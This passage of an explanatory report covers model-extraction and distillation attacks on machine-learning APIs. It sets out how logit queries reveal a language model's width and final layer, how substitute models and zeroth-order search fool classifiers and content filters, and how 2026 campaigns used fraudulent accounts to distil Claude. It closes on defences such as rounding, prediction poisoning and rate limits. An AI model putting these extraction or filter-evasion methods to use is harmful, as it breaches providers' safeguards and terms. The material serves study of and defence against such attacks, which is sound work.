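$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + \beta$$

Each query therefore supplies one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ independent queries settle them all.

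Take a forest detector with $d = 2$, which uses only the greenness and brightness of a photograph. Three queries might return:

| Greenness | Brightness | Probability of forest | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 |

The first row gives $\beta = 0.5$. The weight on greenness is $2.5 - 0.5 = 2$, and the weight on brightness is $-0.5 - 0.5 = -1$. The user can calculate the detector's answer to any photograph. If the API rounded to two decimals, the estimated weights would be 1.95 and −0.98. The rounding hardly matters here, though it would cripple a zeroth-order search.

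These subtractions are finite differences. For a neural network, they give the slopes at only one point, but the log-odds of a logistic regression have the same slopes everywhere, so measuring them once is enough to describe the whole model.

Tramèr and colleagues copied a series of two-class models this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. They then trained models in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML, and queried the models as an outsider would.

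| Service | Model | Data | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 |

Every copy matched the original on all the inputs the team tested. The digit model has ten classes and 64 input numbers, so copying it took $10 \times 65 = 650$ queries, which cost seven cents. The census model took more queries because Amazon sorts numbers into bins before using them, and the team had to find the bin edges.

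Decision trees have no linear equation to solve. A tree applies a series of tests that lead each input to a leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score. A precise score can therefore identify the leaf, and changes in the score show where the tests divide the inputs.

Extraction took more queries when the scores were hidden, but it still worked. With labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 827 queries to make copies of the two-class models that agreed with the originals on over 99% of inputs.

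An extracted model can also expose its training data. Some variants of logistic regression compare each input with stored training examples, and those examples are among the unknowns in the equations. Tramèr and colleagues solved for them and recovered recognisable handwritten digits. They also copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in its training data. Reconstructing the faces directly through the API would have taken about 800,000 queries.

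### Why deep networks are harder

Jagielski and colleagues extended exact extraction to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The output of such a network is piecewise linear, and its slope changes where a neuron switches on or off. The change in slope gives the weights into that neuron, up to a scale factor. Once the weights into every neuron are known, solving a system of linear equations gives the last layer.

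Copying a digit classifier with 50,000 weights took about 600,000 queries, and the copy gave the same answer as the original on all 10,000 test digits. With 100,000 weights, the attack took 1.2 million queries and the copy disagreed on two digits. Both attacks used about 12 queries per weight. The method also needs raw logits with 64-bit precision. In deeper networks, creases from different layers mix, and small errors in one layer grow in the next.

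There are also networks that would take too many queries to copy exactly. A classifier might behave normally unless three particular pixels have three exact values. With 256 levels per pixel, a user would have to try up to 16.8 million combinations to find the exception. Jagielski and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the network's width. A copy could omit the exception and still be faithful, because those pixel values almost never occur together in real photographs.

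### The width of a language model

A language model ends with a large matrix multiplication. Its earlier layers summarise the text so far in a list $g$ of $h$ numbers, and the last layer, a matrix $W$, turns that list into one logit for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wg$$

The model's hidden width, $h$, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. Two concurrent papers showed that this difference reveals the width: *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024).

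Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and two prompts produce the logits $(1, 0, 2, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1, -1)$. Every other list of logits it produces must be a weighted sum of these two. If a new list begins with 3 and 2, it is three times the first list plus twice the second, so its remaining entries are 8 and 1.

For a real model, suppose a user collects the logits for $n$ prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then $Q = WH$, where $H$ holds the $n$ hidden lists, and

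$$\mathrm{rank}(Q) \le h$$

The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. It normally rises with each new prompt until it reaches $h$. Log probabilities work as well as logits because they differ only by a constant for each prompt.

Rounding errors make the stopping point hard to see, so both teams used singular values, which measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction and drop sharply after the $h$-th. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues measured a width of 2,047. On GPT-2 Small they measured 757, because the model uses only that many of its 768 dimensions.

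The same calculation also recovers the last layer, as $\tilde W = WG$ with an unknown invertible matrix $G$. The ambiguity is unavoidable at this stage, because

$$(WG)(G^{-1}g) = Wg$$

and the outputs are therefore the same for every $G$.

The commercial APIs of the time returned log probabilities for only the five or so most likely tokens. They also let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens by a known amount, which developers use to steer or restrict what a model writes. Users could combine the two features to reconstruct the full list of logits. With OpenAI's approval, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models.

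| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The number of queries needed to find the width ranged from under 2 million for ada to under 40 million for the gpt-3.5-turbo models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the team not to publish those of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models.

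Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. Their singular values dropped at around 4,600, but they settled on 4,096 because widths are often powers of two and corrupted answers would inflate the count. The first reason is fairly weak, since the width of babbage-002 is not a power of two. They also suggest that the model has about 7 billion active parameters, like other models of that width, but this guess depends on their guess about the width.

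Knowing the width and the last layer is not enough to run the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. It would help a little with distillation. Once a user has mapped the space that the logits occupy, a few thousand entries determine the rest of the list, as in the toy example. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this would reduce the number of queries needed to obtain one full distribution from 20,000 to 800. By comparison, an image classifier that returns all its probabilities supplies a complete soft label in a single query.

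Honest customers can use the same information to detect changes a provider has made. If the outputs change but the space they occupy does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the space changes, the last layer has changed too. This would be useful to someone who had used many queries to tune a prompt for one version of a model.

### What followed

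Google and OpenAI changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The changes made the attack harder or more expensive, since it costs about ten times as much without log probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (October 2025) reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log probabilities, and only for a handful of models. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model from September 2026, does not return them, so the cheaper version of the published attack does not work on it.

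Many models rescale their hidden lists to lie on a sphere, which $W$ stretches into an ellipsoid. Carlini and colleagues also showed that fitting this ellipsoid reduces the unknown $G$ from any invertible matrix to a rotation or reflection. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) develops this idea and looks for traces of the layer below. If that layer has a narrow bottleneck, the hidden lists lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the rank suggests. This reveals something about the layer's shape but does not recover its weights.

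The ellipsoid also serves as a signature, because an output that lies on it almost certainly came from that model. According to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), the best known method for finding the ellipsoid takes a number of queries proportional to $h^3$, so doubling the width $h$ requires eight times as many. The fit that sharpens a stolen layer therefore takes far more queries than finding the width. The number of queries needed also makes the ellipsoid hard to copy, but it is still unknown whether someone could forge individual outputs.

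Detailed scores can expose the input too. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, reconstructed hidden prompts from the probabilities a model gave over several tokens. Because the outputs are low-dimensional, they could compress those probabilities without losing information. In one test, they recovered 60% of prompts exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier result. *What do your logits know?* (2026) finds that the 20 highest logits are enough to predict, better than chance, details of the input that the model was not asked about. A company that passes on a model's scores may therefore reveal more of its private prompt or a user's data than it intends.

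### Gradients for fooling the model

A student also helps attackers fool the API model. Because they have the student's weights, they can compute which small change to a picture most increases the student's loss. Such changes often transfer, meaning they also fool the API model.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this on digit classifiers that they had trained with three commercial services. They trained the student, which they called a substitute, on labels alone. They started with about 100 pictures and doubled the set each round by adding altered versions, so $n$ initial pictures lead to $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries after $\rho$ rounds.

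| Service | Queries | Altered digits that fooled the API model |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 800 | 96.2% |
| Google | 800 | 88.9% |
| MetaMind | 6,400 | 78.7% |

The alterations were noticeable, since each pixel could change by 30% of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits.

The MetaMind substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, so an inaccurate substitute can still be good enough for evasion. Evasion depends on whether the substitute's gradients resemble the API model's. Papernot and colleagues found that they did for their small networks. In the BETA experiments on larger image classifiers, the gradients of the two models' entropy were almost unrelated, so an attacker can't count on transfer.

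A provider gains little by making the API model's gradients useless. Papernot and colleagues tested a defence that shrinks a classifier's gradients around its training images. The defence stopped attacks that used those gradients directly, but the substitute model still had useful gradients.

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) estimated the slopes from the target model's outputs, without a substitute. A colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so estimating one full gradient by symmetric differences takes 536,406 queries, two for each value. To avoid this, they measured 128 slopes at a time and searched for a coarse 32 × 32 pattern, which they enlarged to fit the picture. With up to 384,000 queries per picture, they fooled an ImageNet classifier on 88.9% of pictures. Making it label one picture of a bagel as a grand piano took about 3.9 million queries.

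They also compared the two approaches on smaller pictures. The substitute column shows the better of two variants.

| Goal | Substitute | Direct zeroth-order attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, any wrong answer | 40.6% | 100% |
| Digits, a chosen wrong answer | 26.7% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong answer | 76.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, a chosen wrong answer | 11.5% | 96.8% |

The direct attack was far more reliable but needed far more queries. By Papernot and colleagues' formula, training the substitute took about 4,800 queries in total, regardless of how many pictures were attacked. The direct attack allowed up to 768,000 queries per run, and up to nine runs per picture to find the best setting.

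Zeroth-order optimisation did much better here than it did at adapting CLIP or GPT-4o, probably because the task is easier. An attacker has to change one picture enough to cross a nearby decision boundary, while a customer needs a single border that improves the answers for every photograph. Chen and colleagues also ran their target models locally and saw the scores at full precision, so they could use a probe of only 0.0001 per pixel.

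Direct attacks now need fewer queries than these older counts, because they exploit structure in the gradient, such as the sparsity that Cai and colleagues used in 2021. The output of APIs has also changed, in a way that favours substitute models. A chat model that returns only text provides little numerical output for estimating gradients by finite differences, but Papernot and colleagues needed only labels to train their substitute.

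Their size makes current models hard to copy in full, but a small student may be enough to imitate a single decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* argues that only a handful of companies could train a substitute for GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. But an attacker who wants to get spam past a filter only has to imitate the filter's decision to block or allow a message. Some content filters, such as OpenAI's moderation service, also still return detailed scores.

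## Distillation of commercial language models without permission

A competitor can give its own model some of a commercial language model's skills by training it on answers from the API, though nobody has found a way to copy a current language model in full through its API. In 2026, American AI companies and US government agencies accused eight Chinese companies of training models on API answers without permission, using millions of queries.

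### The accusations and the evidence

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed figures. It attributed over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer), made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave much larger numbers and covered seven companies.

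| Company | February count | September count | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | None given | – |
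| SenseTime | – | None given | – |

Anthropic says that the companies used false accounts and resellers, and that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

The number of exchanges differs from the number of training examples. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers to those customers as the work of its own model, Kimi. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic counts all of this as distillation. Moonshot's forwarding also exposed third parties, because some requests contained working passwords or internal company documents.

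Anthropic based its February attributions on network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these attributions without the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

Other American providers have made similar complaints, which makes the accusations harder to dismiss. OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek kept trying to distil leading American models, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). OpenAI also said that people at DeepSeek had written programs to query American models and collect the answers for training, Just Security reports. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000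 prompts aimed at one model's reasoning but didn't name the culprit, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Some evidence is also public. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications and found several military-linked institutions using the outputs of American models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026).

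In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating both V3 and R1, so the agencies may have named the right models but misdated the distillation.

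The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model at the time. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3. That might leave time for some late fine-tuning, but hardly for more. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). Anthropic says that most requests in Moonshot's campaign went to its Opus models.

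The Chinese government rejected the advisory. The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Foreign Ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

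DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of this accusation. In 2025, a House committee found it "highly likely" that the company had used unlawful distillation to create R1, according to Mahmood's (2026) testimony to that committee. When *Nature* published the R1 paper later that year, DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They added that its base model had been trained on web pages, which may have contained AI-generated text.

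### Why it takes millions of queries

For the EuroSAT customer, 160 answers are enough because the student already has useful visual features and has only one decision to learn. A general model is meant to write code, operate software, solve mathematical problems and do much else. Learning one of these skills may help only a little with the others, so the training data has to cover them all.

Lambert gives a size of about a million prompts for the datasets used in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model trains on example answers. A thousand kinds of task with a thousand examples each are enough to reach that size. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, a study of reasoning data, used 1.89 million queries.

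Text also gives the student less information than the probabilities an image classifier returns. The step-by-step reasoning behind an answer is more informative than the answer alone, so many of the campaigns tried to obtain it.

A single training example can take many exchanges. A programming agent sends the model a new request each time it reads a file, edits it or runs a test. If a typical task took 50 requests, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover 260,000 tasks. Grading a student model's attempts can also take many requests. The grading method of Hong and colleagues needs at least 13 calls per problem. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against criteria in a similar way.

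In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert responded to Anthropic's February figures by estimating the volume of text involved. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3, an open model Lambert helped build, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. However, an agent's requests often repeat text from earlier steps, so the amount of distinct text may be much smaller.

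### How much distillation contributes

The advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) agreed that the evidence of distillation is strong but thought distillation unlikely to be the only or even the main reason that Chinese developers keep up. Toner leads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

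A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the companies' models nor their data, and that such a test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Both sides therefore rely on indirect evidence.

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS makes a similar argument using Lambert's estimate, saying that even divided among three companies, the tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". That dataset had about 6.4 billion tokens, and a third of Lambert's estimate is 50 to 133 billion, or about 8 to 21 times as many.

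An equal division also misrepresents DeepSeek's share, which was only 150,000 exchanges. By Lambert's method, these come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. That was before the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in two weeks of July, which are much harder to dismiss as a small experiment.

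CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not distil unless it helped them. That seems right, but distillation can be useful without being the main source of progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, compares the practice with that of American companies, which pay human experts to write out solutions. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but getting solutions from a model is cheaper and quicker. In that case, losing access to the model would raise their costs without stopping them.

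A related explanation is that independent laboratories distil because they lack the data that large technology companies get from their other businesses. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* supported this by noting that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling. Anthropic has since attributed the biggest campaign it has identified to Alibaba, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the practice.

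The narrowing gap between American and Chinese models suggests distillation but proves little. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another think tank, tracks the gap with an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The best Chinese models were roughly 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. SCSP concedes that this convergence doesn't establish causation. Most of the narrowing also came before the campaigns that Anthropic counted, which weakens the argument.

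Reinforcement learning is the main technical reason to expect distillation to have a limited effect. Companies now build much of a model's reasoning ability by having it attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The attempts have to be the model's own, so another model's answers can't replace them. Lambert considers distilled examples a useful start to this process, especially in a subject new to the student model, but expects them to account for a shrinking share of the final performance.

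DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* cites this as proof that a model can learn to reason without distillation, though less efficiently. CNAS stresses the efficiency, since a model with a better start solves more of the problems and so learns more from each round of training. Both positions can be right, because distillation could save a lot of computing without being necessary.

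### What the experiments found

Early experiments suggested that imitation mostly transfers style rather than accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mainly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but on benchmarks the students closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. Increasing the data from 25 to 150 million tokens brought essentially no improvement for a 13-billion-parameter model.

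Later students did much better, at least in mathematics and science. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into smaller models. That is about 27 times as much data as Gudibande and colleagues used. R1's answers also include its full reasoning, and the students, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, were already stronger models. The table gives their scores on the AIME mathematics contest and on GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions.

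| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scores only a little above chance on GPQA, so the student's own capacity still matters a lot. Gudibande and colleagues had also concluded that a better base model helps more than additional imitation data. The results may also overstate what a company can get from a closed model, because R1's weights and full reasoning are public, while companies hide the reasoning of the strongest commercial models. Ye and colleagues, for example, found that sequence-level distillation from ordinary GPT-5 Chat answers barely improved their student.

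A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and have often done better with smaller ones. If so, cutting off the best American models would hurt Chinese companies less than the models' rankings suggest.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the computing needed several-fold overall, but calls the evidence weak. On MATH, a set of mathematical problems, distillation from R1 helped as much as increasing pretraining well over tenfold, but the gain on GPQA was much smaller. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing, which is roughly what Chinese companies face. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

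A White House memorandum of April 2026 says that models distilled without authorisation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) argues that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. A company can make a distilled model better than its teacher by adding its own reinforcement learning.

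Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who blames the delay partly on safeguards against distillation, which Anthropic and others had strengthened during the year. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* says Chinese developers have long relied on distillation.

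The delay is evidence against the view that losing access would hardly matter. It is more consistent with access saving a lot of time and money than with either extreme. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from one late model and an anonymous source, and new American limits on computing arrived in the same month.

### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards against misuse don't transfer to a model distilled from it. The White House memorandum warns that distillers can also "deliberately strip security protocols" from their models, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

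Providers run separate classifiers that screen prompts and answers. These classifiers are not part of the model, so a student model trained on its answers can't inherit them. The student could learn to refuse dangerous requests from examples of the original model's refusals, but a company that wants the student to learn programming has little reason to collect refusals and would probably discard any that turned up.

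Anthropic also says that, in its own research, distilling a leading model could help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. It gives no figures and doesn't describe the experiment. If the result holds, a student can gain general reasoning skill, and the dangers that come with it, from data that looks harmless and contains no refusals.

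In a related test, the interpretability company CTGT trained students on the outputs of a DeepSeek model and measured censorship with pairs of political questions (*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*). The DeepSeek model showed a gap of 45 points, while every student's gap stayed within one point of its starting model's. The training data contained nothing politically sensitive about China, and the teacher and students had different starting weights. The test didn't cover safety refusals, but it supports the idea that a restriction doesn't transfer when the training data doesn't include the restricted topic.

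The students in this test kept the behaviour of their base models. A distilled model's safety may therefore depend more on its base model and its developer's own safety training than on the teacher. A developer can also pass on restrictions deliberately. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those topics.

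### The legal position

Contracts are the clearest obstacle to distillation. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. This probably wouldn't cover the EuroSAT customer's student model, which doesn't compete with a general chat model. Lambert notes that academics and small American developers used to worry about such terms, but that providers took no action against them.

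Toner describes the Chinese companies' conduct as a breach of contract, which a provider would normally have to pursue in a civil court. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law has a clear, usable definition of distillation.

Intellectual property law is an uncertain alternative. American copyright protects only works with a human author, which excludes most of what a model writes by itself. Trade secret law may offer more protection. Toner suggests that distillation could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data.

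Using false accounts to access a model may be easier to prosecute than training on its outputs. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may count as wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers. Those laws would apply whether or not the user then trained a model.

Much of the American government's response in 2026 has been warnings and offers of help. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish distillers. In its memorandum the next day, the White House promised to help companies defend themselves. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told agencies to partner with companies for this purpose. The September advisory recommended improving detection, sharing more information, and subtly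 altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

The government has been slower to impose penalties. In June, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, it had still not listed any developer of open Chinese models over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

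Listing a company might not stop distillation. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat answers from an API as controlled exports, so American providers might still be allowed to serve a listed company. It recommends an emergency order that would forbid this.

Parts of the American industry oppose broad restrictions. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. Toner also warned the Senate that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for example by restricting how American companies offer their products or by diverting resources from detecting cyberattacks.

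The strongest measure so far restricts access to computing rather than distillation itself. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as an interim final rule. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A company with fewer chips can also make less use of the answers it collects for distillation.

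## Defences, and what they cost honest users

Zeroth-order optimisation needs millions of precise answers, while distillation can work with a few imprecise ones. A provider that makes its answers less precise or limits their number will therefore tend to stop zeroth-order methods first, even though those methods don't give the customer a copy of the model. None of the studies described so far tested both methods against the same defence, so the evidence for this unequal effect comes from calculations and separate experiments.

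### Coarser answers

The simplest defence is to return fewer digits or fewer classes. This does little against distillation. Rounding to two decimals lowered the performance of the copied models in Knockoff Nets by only about 1%. But the same rounding turns nearly every slope in a finite-difference estimate into zero.

Returning only labels hurts student models. On EuroSAT, it left AReS about nine points below local training without the API. It hurts zeroth-order search even more, because most of the small changes the search tries don't change the label.

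Results from the paid services are some indirect evidence that rounding affects the methods unequally. AReS worked with both GPT-4o's written confidence scores and Clarifai's real probabilities, while BAR and BlackVIP worked only with Clarifai's. But the two services differ in many other ways, so a proper test would use one model and vary only the rounding.

Rounding or withholding probability scores hurts honest users only if they use those scores. Suppose a customer screens satellite photographs for illegal clearings, and missing one costs 500 times as much as having a person check a photograph. A check is worthwhile whenever the probability of a clearing is above 1/500, or 0.002. An API that rounds to two decimals returns zero for everything below 0.005, so the customer can't tell photographs between 0.002 and 0.005, which are worth checking, from those below 0.002. If the API returns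 only labels, the customer can't set a threshold at all. The provider could offer full scores to customers it has vetted, but this would help established firms more than new ones.

### Deliberate errors

A provider can also add noise. Suppose it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each probability, and fixes the error for each input so that the same photograph always gets the same answer. If $\xi_i$ is the error for class $i$, the slope of the student's loss becomes

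$$q_i - p_i - \xi_i$$

The errors average out to about $0.05/\sqrt{160} = 0.004$ over 160 photographs, which hardly disturbs training. In a finite difference, the two errors differ by about 0.07, more than 1,000 times the true change of about 0.00005 from a probe of 0.01. Plain noise is therefore mainly a defence against zeroth-order optimisation.

Prediction poisoning chooses the errors to mislead a student. The provider trains a stand-in for the student and works out which way an honest answer $p$ would move the stand-in's weights. It then returns a nearby answer that moves them in as different a direction as possible:

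$$\tilde p = \arg\min_{p'}\ \cos(Gp',\,Gp) \quad\text{with } \lVert p' - p\rVert \le \epsilon$$

Column $j$ of $G$ is the gradient of $\ln q_j$ with respect to the stand-in's weights, and $\epsilon$ limits how much the returned answer may differ from the original. For example, suppose the API model gives a photograph 0.60 for forest, 0.30 for pasture and 0.10 for river, while the student gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Training on the unaltered answer would raise the student's forest score and lower its river score. If the API returns 0.52, 0.05 and 0.43 instead, forest is still the top class, but training raises the student's river score and lowers its pasture score.

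Altering the returned probabilities while keeping the label correct protects the model no better than returning only labels, because a student model can learn from labels. It may also harm honest users more than rounding does. A customer who sees a rounded score knows that digits are missing, but one who reads a 43% chance of river cannot tell that the model computed 10%.

A provider can poison only the answers it gives to suspicious accounts, as the American agencies' September advisory recommended for suspected distillers. Most honest users then lose nothing, but those the provider wrongly suspects get false numbers without warning, which is arguably worse than a refusal.

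### Limits and prices

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in an issue brief that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can obtain. The obvious defence is to limit queries, but a limit affects distillation and zeroth-order optimisation very unequally because they need such different numbers of queries. The table shows how long several jobs would take at 1,000 queries a day.

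| Job | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on EuroSAT | 160 | Under a day |
| AReS on all ten tasks | 16,704 | 17 days |
| Copying the bird classifier with unrelated photographs | 60,000 | 2 months |
| Sorting a million photographs with the API | 1 million | 2.7 years |
| BAR on EuroSAT, at its average rate on CLIP | 5.9 million | 16 years |
| MAZE, extraction without pictures | 30 million | 82 years |

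The limit would block both the zeroth-order method and extraction without images. It would also block honest customers who use the product heavily, but it would barely affect someone training a student model.

Raising prices would add far more to the bills of honest heavy users than to the cost of adapting the model. If GPT-4o's price rose tenfold, AReS would cost $3 instead of 30 cents, while a million ordinary classifications would cost $18,000 instead of $1,800. The higher bill would also give heavy users another reason to train a student model.

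Limits make more sense against the copying of a general language model, which takes millions of exchanges. Even there, a cap on each account has to be low, because the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came through about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. Plenty of ordinary developers send more than that. Xu (许) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on a Chinese financial news site, that Anthropic now applies stricter limits only to accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning. This spares most honest users, but it depends on recognising the attempts.

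### Unusual patterns of queries

A provider can rarely tell what a single query is for, but it might be able to tell from thousands together. Anthropic looks for large volumes of queries concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would be valuable for training. One of its examples is a request for data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning. Anyone might send such a request once, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

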